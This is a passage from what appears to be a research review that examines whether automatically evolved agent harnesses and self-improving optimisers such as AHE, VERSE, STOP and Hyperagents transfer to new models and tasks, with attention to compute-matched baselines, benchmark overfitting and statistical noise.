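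| Method | Final answer, no tests | Solved in any of five attempts, with tests |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 85.6 |

A single attempt with the seed solved about 68%. Without tests, AHE's shared design averaged slightly less, and with GPT-5.4 the score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. With tests, its single attempts averaged 69.7%, 2.1 points above the seed. Wang and colleagues contrast this with 82.0% for parallel sampling, but that figure counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. The fairer comparison is between 79.0% and 82.0%.

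AHE had no visible advantage over retries, and doubling the budget with Opus 4.6 did not give the shared design an advantage either. The results don't prove that AHE is worse, because the margin of error for one model on 89 tasks is about 10 points. Averaging over three models reduces it only partly, since they attempted the same tasks.

To test for generalization, Wang and colleagues ran AHE on 45 tasks, used 10 others to choose a design and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% with both the seed and the evolved design. Opus gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. On 34 tasks, the margin of error for one model is about 16 points, so a gain as large as AHE's original 7.3 points could have gone unnoticed.

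The edits may explain the poor results. When the design could change for each task, the optimiser mostly recorded facts about past failures, such as the exact version of a program to install. Wang and colleagues argue that a competent agent could usually rediscover such facts within one attempt, so recording them saves time but rarely turns a failure into a success. They had also switched off a part of AHE that looks for designs already tuned to the benchmark. If the original search used this part, some of its gain may have come from other people's designs.

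*VERSE* replies that retries are not a comparable baseline because they adapt to individual tasks and leave no reusable design. This is a fair objection to retries that use hidden tests to choose an answer, since a user with a new task seldom has such tests. But parallel sampling without tests works on any new task and needs no search. Retries and search differ mainly in when they use compute. Five attempts use five times as much compute on every task, while a search uses a lot once and its design may then need only one attempt. For a frozen design on a new target, a fair comparison would give the seed enough retries to match the compute the evolved design uses to run.

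Wang and colleagues also found that changing the design worked better than retrying in one setting. On ARC-AGI-3, the self-rewritten designs scored about 80% higher than repeated play with VISTA's fixed design, under the same limit of 2,000 actions. On five longer games from EdgeBench, where the starting designs were Claude Code and Codex, the average score rose from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4.

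The tools that agents write for themselves seem to explain much of the gain on ARC-AGI-3. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra misread small symbols on the screen. When it could rewrite only its memory, it was still on the second of six levels after 1,415 actions. When it could also write tools, it built one to compare the symbols pixel by pixel and finished the game in 256 actions. A tool for comparing symbols might be useful elsewhere, but each design was developed during a single game and nobody tried it on another.

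### Dividing a gain into parts

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, measure how much of a gain comes from extra computation and how much from shortcuts that suit only the benchmark. They give the seed the same computing budget as the evolved design, for example by letting it vote over several attempts. They also remove any shortcuts they can find from the evolved design. The gain then splits into:

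- **extra computation:** the score of the seed with the larger budget minus the score of the ordinary seed
- **overfitting:** the score of the evolved design minus its score without the shortcuts
- **remainder:** the score of the evolved design without the shortcuts minus the score of the seed with the larger budget

In 21 searches with a significant gain on the search tasks, overfitting explained 54% of the gain on average and extra computation 14%, which leaves about a third unexplained by either. The shares differ greatly between benchmarks. Extra computation explained 49% to 100% of the gain on CREATE, a creativity test that rewards large pools of good answers, but never more than 23% on SWE-bench Verified, where most of the gain remained.

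Even the remainder does not necessarily come from a better design. Two of the SWE-bench designs had a remainder of 100% but did worse than the seed on new tasks. Ding and colleagues treat the remainder as an upper limit because some shortcuts may escape detection. Part of it can also be luck, since the search picks the design with the best score on the search tasks.

One of their examples comes from ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent has to find and move objects. The designs evolved for the two smallest models solved every search task without calling the base model. They relied entirely on fixed rules and a table of likely places for each object. Such a design would keep its full score on the same tasks with any base model, so a model swap would misleadingly suggest that it transfers perfectly.

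### Luck in the search and in the test

The feedback to an optimiser can be noisy. In the logs of 18 searches in *VERSE*, when a validation task switched between failure and success, a rerun confirmed the change only half the time. Among the confirmed changes, the submitted edits fixed 148 validation tasks and broke 134. The net improvement was 14 tasks, or less than one task out of 50 per search. The optimiser also had to predict which training tasks each edit would fix, and only one in ten of these passed in the next round.

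Luck in the search can make a good transfer look bad. Suppose ten designs are equally good, and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about 4.6 points above the designs' true performance. This excess disappears when the winning design runs on new tasks, so its score can drop even if the design transfers well.

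Luck in the target test can have the opposite effect. In *VERSE*, one of three repeated AHE searches found nothing better than the seed, so the unchanged seed went through the final test again. It solved 28.7% of the tasks the first time and 31.8% the second, even though each figure is an average of three evaluations. A design that solves 30.9% would be 2.2 points above the first score and 0.9 below the second.

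Repeated searches also produce different designs. Three HarnessX searches with the same models and tasks produced designs that solved 26.5%, 27.8% and 30.9% of tasks. The transfer tests in *VERSE* used the 30.9% design, and the other two scored lower than the seed.

Most studies report only one search per setting. Zhao, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, planned up to 16 for each method, using four different batches of tasks. One of their benchmarks was τ²-Retail, where an agent serves simulated shop customers and a task counts only if all four attempts succeed. The table gives gains in percentage points on 74 unseen tasks, compared with an existing open-source agent:

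| Search method | Average gain | Best result | Average for the worst batch | Searches with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill climbing | +3.2 | +23.0 | −13.5 | 58% |
| GEPA | −4.7 | +1.4 | −12.2 | 25% |
| MIPROv2 | +6.1 | +9.5 | +1.4 | 100% |
| PRISM | +14.9 | +21.6 | +5.4 | 100% |

Hill climbing, which keeps one design and accepts an edit if the validation score rises, produced the best single result, a gain of 23 points, but failed to improve the agent in 42% of its searches. A paper based on that best search alone would have reported the gain without the failures. Of the other three methods, GEPA evolves prompts, MIPROv2 searches for good combinations of instructions and examples, and PRISM sorts failures by cause and then edits either the prompt or the checks on tool calls. Zhao and colleagues developed PRISM, so its lead needs confirmation from others. On BFCL, a test of function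 calls with 600 unseen tasks per search, every search by every method produced a gain, so searches fail much more often on some benchmarks than on others.

They suggest running several searches, choosing one design by its validation score, and reporting the gain a user would get in an unlucky case (the 5th percentile). On τ²-Retail, this figure is −1.2 points for hill climbing and +10.1 for PRISM. A transfer study could do the same by transferring a design from each of several searches instead of only the single winner.

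Checking that repeated searches make the same changes is not enough, because a search can apparently make the same harmful changes each time. In the experiments with agents in simulated buildings, three independent searches from the same starting agent had 18 of 20 edits in common, but the design from that combination of agent and search method had lost 9 points on new episodes.

### More frequent success or new tasks?

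Even a gain that survives all these comparisons may only make success more frequent, without bringing new tasks within reach. That was mostly the case on LawBench, the test with criminal charges that Kim and colleagues used to separate the two effects. They also ran it with the larger GPT-OSS-120B:

| Base model and design | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, seed | 18.9 | 53 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, evolved | 44.0 | 56 |
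| GPT-OSS-120B, seed | 28.0 | 60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, evolved | 38.7 | 59 |

With one attempt per case (pass@1), the 20B model with the evolved design scores 16 points higher than the 120B model with the seed design. The 120B model leads from 11 attempts on, and is 4 points ahead after 64. Of the 25.1 points that the 20B model gained at pass@1, 21.0 came from cases it had already solved at least once with the seed design.

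With the seed, the gap between pass@1 and pass@64 was 34 points for the 20B model and 32 for the 120B model. The evolved designs closed 25 points of that gap for the 20B model but only 11 for the 120B model. A stronger model can therefore gain less even when it has almost as much room to improve by turning occasional successes into reliable ones. In a transfer test, the gap shows how much a design could gain by making success more reliable, but it doesn't predict the actual gain.

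A design has more ways to make new tasks solvable when the agent can search for information. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and the agent may search twice. The seed design tends to repeat the question in its second search. With that design, Qwen3-8B never found the article on George Litto in 128 attempts at one question about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The evolved design instead searches for the person or thing that the first search identified. It found the article in 125 of 128 attempts and gave the right answer in 122.

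This success was not typical of the hard questions. There were 41 of them, judging by the published percentages. Within 128 attempts, Qwen3-8B solved 29 with the seed and 29 or 30 with the evolved designs, while the larger Qwen3-32B solved 32 with the seed. Kim and colleagues then ran a new search with more hard questions. It raised pass@1 on the hard test questions from 56.9% to 59.3%, but the number solved at least once stayed at 30. The two-question difference between this result and Qwen3-32B's is too small to show that the larger model can solve more hard questions, but the evolved designs clearly added very little to the number solved at least once.

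The results were better on AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-120B solved 52 hard tasks at least once with the seed design and 56 to 58 with the evolved designs, out of what appear to be 63. At high effort, it solved 58 with the seed design.

Whether such gains transfer to a stronger model depends on what that model can do without the design. A larger model may write the better second query by itself, in which case the evolved search step adds nothing. If it repeats the question, as the smaller model does, it won't retrieve the article it needs, and the design should help it just as much. Running the 8B model's design on Qwen3-32B would test this for HotpotQA. For AppWorld, the equivalent test is to run the medium-effort designs at high effort and see whether they solve more than 58 hard tasks.

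## Does an evolved improver carry over to new models and tasks?

In two experiments, evolved improvers carried over to new tasks, where they clearly beat the improvers their searches had started from. But those starting improvers were very simple, so a good hand-written one might have done as well as the evolved ones. In a third experiment, with new executors, optimisers that had evolved themselves did no better than optimisers that had not. All three experiments changed the tasks or the executor, but apparently none changed the model behind the improver.

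### Moving the improver instead of the design

An *improver* is the set of prompts, tools, notes and code that an optimiser uses to study failures and propose changes. In most searches, a person writes the improver and it stays fixed, but some searches evolve it too.

An improver could transfer to a new model or task even if none of the designs it has built do. A frozen design has to work there unchanged, but an improver runs a new search, in which it can respond to new failures and build a different design. Checking that an edit breaks nothing, for example, should help in that search whatever the task is.

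This kind of transfer costs more than frozen transfer, because the user needs scored tasks from the target and has to pay for a search. An unevolved improver might also find a gain there, so the relevant measure is:

improver's gain = score of the design built by the evolved improver − score of the design built by the unevolved improver

Both improvers should start from the same design and have the same models, tasks and budget.

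### From one puzzle to five other problems

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) evolved an improver by applying it to its own code. The improver I is a Python program that takes a scoring function u, a solution s and access to a language model L, and returns a new solution, I(u, s, L). The seed improver asks the model for several improved versions of the solution and returns the highest-scoring one.

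To improve itself, the program receives its own code as the solution. The score of a new version is the average result when that version works on an ordinary problem:

score of I = average of u(I(u, s, L))

In the source problem, each string of ten bits has a label that depends on whether a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd number of ones, and some labels are wrong. The solution is a program that predicts the correct labels of new strings. The prompts for self-improvement contained only placeholders for the problem, so GPT-4 could not write tricks specific to it into the improver. The problem still influenced the search, because the scores came from it.

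Zelikman and colleagues took one of the better improvers after four rounds and ran it, unchanged, on five new problems. The table gives the score of the starting solution and the scores after each improver had worked on it:

| Problem | Starting solution | Seed improver | Evolved improver | Improver's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String puzzle from a programming contest | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% | +12.4 |
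| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% | +1.5 |
| Satisfying a logical formula (3-SAT) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% | +53.9 |
| Splitting a network in two (maxcut) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% | +15.5 |
| Bit puzzle without wrong labels | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% | +22.4 |

The evolved improver did better on all five problems, although the last is an easier version of the source puzzle and the gain on the assignment problem is small. The scores have no error margins and come from a single improver, so it is unclear how often another run would have produced one that transfers equally well.

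It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from making more attempts. The seed improver requests one set of candidates and stops, even if its budget allows more, while evolved improvers can keep going. One from a ten-round run keeps the three best solutions, alternates between refining them and trying more unusual ideas, and stops when it makes no progress.

A simple alternative is to repeat the seed's procedure on the best solution so far until the budget runs out. This scored 64.2% on the source puzzle, compared with about 61% for the seed. Zelikman and colleagues did not report this comparison for the five new problems. So on those problems, the evolved improver beat an unevolved one under the same limits, but it may not beat an unevolved one that uses as much of the budget.

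Weaker models failed to produce a good improver. With GPT-3.5, only 3 of 25 runs improved the score on the source puzzle by at least 3%, and the average score fell over successive rounds. The model often proposed reasonable approaches, such as genetic algorithms, but implemented them badly. For example, one strategy replaced random pieces of text in the code, which did little harm to a short solution but ruined the longer improver. With Mixtral, an open-weight model, performance also fell, but more slowly because most of its changes were trivial.

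The starting score doesn't explain the difference, since the seed improver did better with GPT-3.5 (65%) than with GPT-4 (61%). But each model had to write its improver as well as use it, so these runs don't show whether an improver written by GPT-4 would have helped GPT-3.5, which is what a direct test of transfer to a weaker model would measure.

### From paper review to grading mathematics

The Darwin Gödel Machine lets an agent rewrite its own code, but the agent gets its instructions on what to improve from a fixed, hand-written step. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this step editable too. A hyperagent is a single program that combines a task agent, which does the tasks, with a meta agent, the improver, which edits both agents.

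Five searches of 100 iterations each worked on two kinds of task at once: predicting whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper, and writing a reward function, the scoring rule with which a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk. The target task, which none of the searches had used, was to grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems as incorrect, partly correct, almost correct or correct. The executor also changed, from GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet to o4-mini, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet ran the meta agent throughout.

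Zhang and colleagues transferred one hyperagent from each search, choosing the one whose descendants had improved on it most rather than the one with the highest score. They multiplied each descendant's gain over the hyperagent by 0.6 for every generation separating the two, then averaged the results. A 10-point gain by a child counts as 6 points, and the same gain by a grandchild counts as 3.6. They used only results from the source tasks to make this choice.

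On the new task, the transferred task agents initially scored 0%, so frozen transfer failed completely. The transferred meta agents, now frozen themselves, then had 50 iterations to build better task agents. To find out which part mattered, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with only one part transferred and the other reset to its original version. The table gives each run's improvement on 100 test problems, in percentage points:

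| Transferred part | Five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 1, 0, 0, 13 | 0 |
| Task agent only | 56, 10, 0, 0, 19 | 10 |
| Meta agent only | 66, 63, 57, 55, 62 | 62 |
| Both | 63, 63, 60, 54, 63 | 63 |

Every run with a transferred meta agent beat every run with neither part transferred, even though the unevolved improver had the same 50 iterations. If the meta agent made no difference, there would be a 1 in 252 chance that all five runs with only that part would beat all five with neither. This is the clearest case of an improver that transfers when the design it belongs to does not.

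The size of the gain is less informative. The original task agent scored 0% because its answers had the wrong format, so its score is weak evidence of how well o4-mini can grade. Until a new version fixes the format, every score is zero and the search has almost nothing to guide it. A large part of the 62 points may therefore come from one early format fix. Giving o4-mini a plain grading prompt with the correct answer format would show how large that part is.

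The unevolved meta agent was also very basic. Its prompt was an instruction to modify any part of the code, with no instruction to improve it. An evolved version's prompt included instructions to study the evaluation results, identify weaknesses and improve the agent. Anyone could have written those instructions by hand, so the experiment doesn't show whether the evolved improver is better than a sensible hand-written one.

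Results on the source tasks give some reason for doubt. Zhang and colleagues also ran the Darwin search there with instructions rewritten by hand for the two kinds of task. This version scored 59.0% on paper review and 34.8% on the robot task, compared with 71.0% and 37.2% for the hyperagents, and neither difference was statistically significant. Agents from these Darwin searches produced no gains as improvers on mathematics grading, but that test apparently used the Darwin search's standard instructions, which ask for better coding, rather than instructions written for grading.

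Evolved hyperagents also have more elaborate features, which record scores over time and keep notes on what worked. In one note, a hyperagent compares an agent that rejects too many papers with a more balanced but less accurate one, and plans to combine them. Keeping such notes can also be useful for grading mathematics, even though the content of this one is useless there. Zhang and colleagues credit these features for the transfer, but they did not remove them one at a time to check.

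With a longer search, the advantage mostly disappeared. When the meta agents could keep revising themselves for 200 iterations, searches that started from transferred hyperagents reached a median of 64.0%, compared with 61.0% for those that started from the original hyperagent, and the difference was not statistically significant. The transferred improver had already reached 63.0% after 50 iterations, so its main benefit may be a shorter search.

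Whether this saves money depends on how often someone reuses the improver. Based on the published token estimates, the original 100-iteration search used about 84 million tokens. On mathematics grading, 50 iterations with the evolved improver would use about 22 million, and a fresh 200-iteration search would use about 88 million. For one new task, evolving the improver and then using it would use more tokens than starting afresh (106 million against 88 million). From the second new task, it would use fewer tokens in total, if a fresh search needs all 200 iterations.

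A transferred meta agent also improved ProofAutoGrader, a strong hand-made grader, from 67.0% to 70.0% on the test problems and from 56.1% to 60.1% on the full benchmark, which includes problems used in the search. This result shows that a search can improve a good design, but without a matching run using an unevolved meta agent, it doesn't show that the meta agent's earlier evolution helped.

### With a new executor

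In one search reported in *VERSE*, a self-revising optimiser's first edit fixed three validation tasks but broke two others, because the optimiser had tested the edit only on tasks it was meant to fix. The optimiser then added a rule to test every draft on two failing tasks and one that already passes. It also wrote a tool that counts common failures, such as attempts to install packages without an internet connection. The rule should help with any executor, but the failures the tool counts are specific to one executor and environment. An improver, like an agent design, can therefore mix general content with content specific to one setting.

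For the transfer test, two optimisers that had evolved with the small executor got two more rounds with Qwen3-Coder-480B or DeepSeek V3.2. They either continued from their old design for the small model or restarted from the seed design. *VERSE* also reports moves between SWE-rebench and Terminal-Bench with the small executor. In the table, the fixed optimisers are the four that had VERSE's testing tools but could not revise themselves. Scores are average percentages of tasks solved after two rounds:

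| Move | Seed, no search | Fixed optimisers, from old designs | Evolved optimisers, from old designs | Evolved optimisers, from the seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To Qwen, SWE-rebench | 13.9 | 18.9 | 17.1 | 15.3 |
| To DeepSeek, SWE-rebench | 28.1 | 26.8 | 26.7 | 23.8 |
| SWE-rebench to Terminal-Bench | 37.1 | 35.1 | 38.6 | 40.3 |
| Terminal-Bench to SWE-rebench | 28.7 | 31.3 | 30.4 | 29.2 |

With the new executors, the evolved optimisers had no advantage on SWE-rebench. The closest comparison is between two versions of HarnessX with VERSE's tools, one fixed and one self-evolving. Their designs started with almost equal scores on DeepSeek. After two rounds, the fixed optimiser's design solved 33.0% of tasks and the evolved optimiser's design solved 27.2%. With 108 tasks, a difference of this size could be due to chance. In the same executor swaps on Terminal-Bench, the evolved optimisers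 averaged about 3 points more than the fixed ones with Qwen and 1 point less with DeepSeek.

Restarting from the seed tests an improver more cleanly because the result doesn't depend on the quality of the old design. However, no fixed optimiser was restarted from the seed with these executors, so there is no equal-budget comparison. Two rounds may also be too few, since the original searches on SWE-rebench had six.

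The move from SWE-rebench to Terminal-Bench looks more promising. The two evolved optimisers restarted from the seed, and their designs solved 41.2% and 39.3% of the tasks. *VERSE* suggests that the optimiser's way of diagnosing and testing failures carries over between kinds of task. But the comparison handicapped the fixed optimisers, which had to start from designs that had done worse than the seed on Terminal-Bench.

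A separate experiment in *VERSE* allows a fairer comparison. In it, an optimiser, apparently of the same kind as the one that reached 41.2%, started on Terminal-Bench with the seed design and no notes or tools of its own. Its design solved 39.3% of tasks after two rounds and 40.5% after three. The evolved optimiser led by 1.9 points after two rounds, which is fewer than two of the 89 tasks and far too small a difference to rule out chance. Repeating both searches several times from the seed would show whether the earlier evolution saves any rounds.
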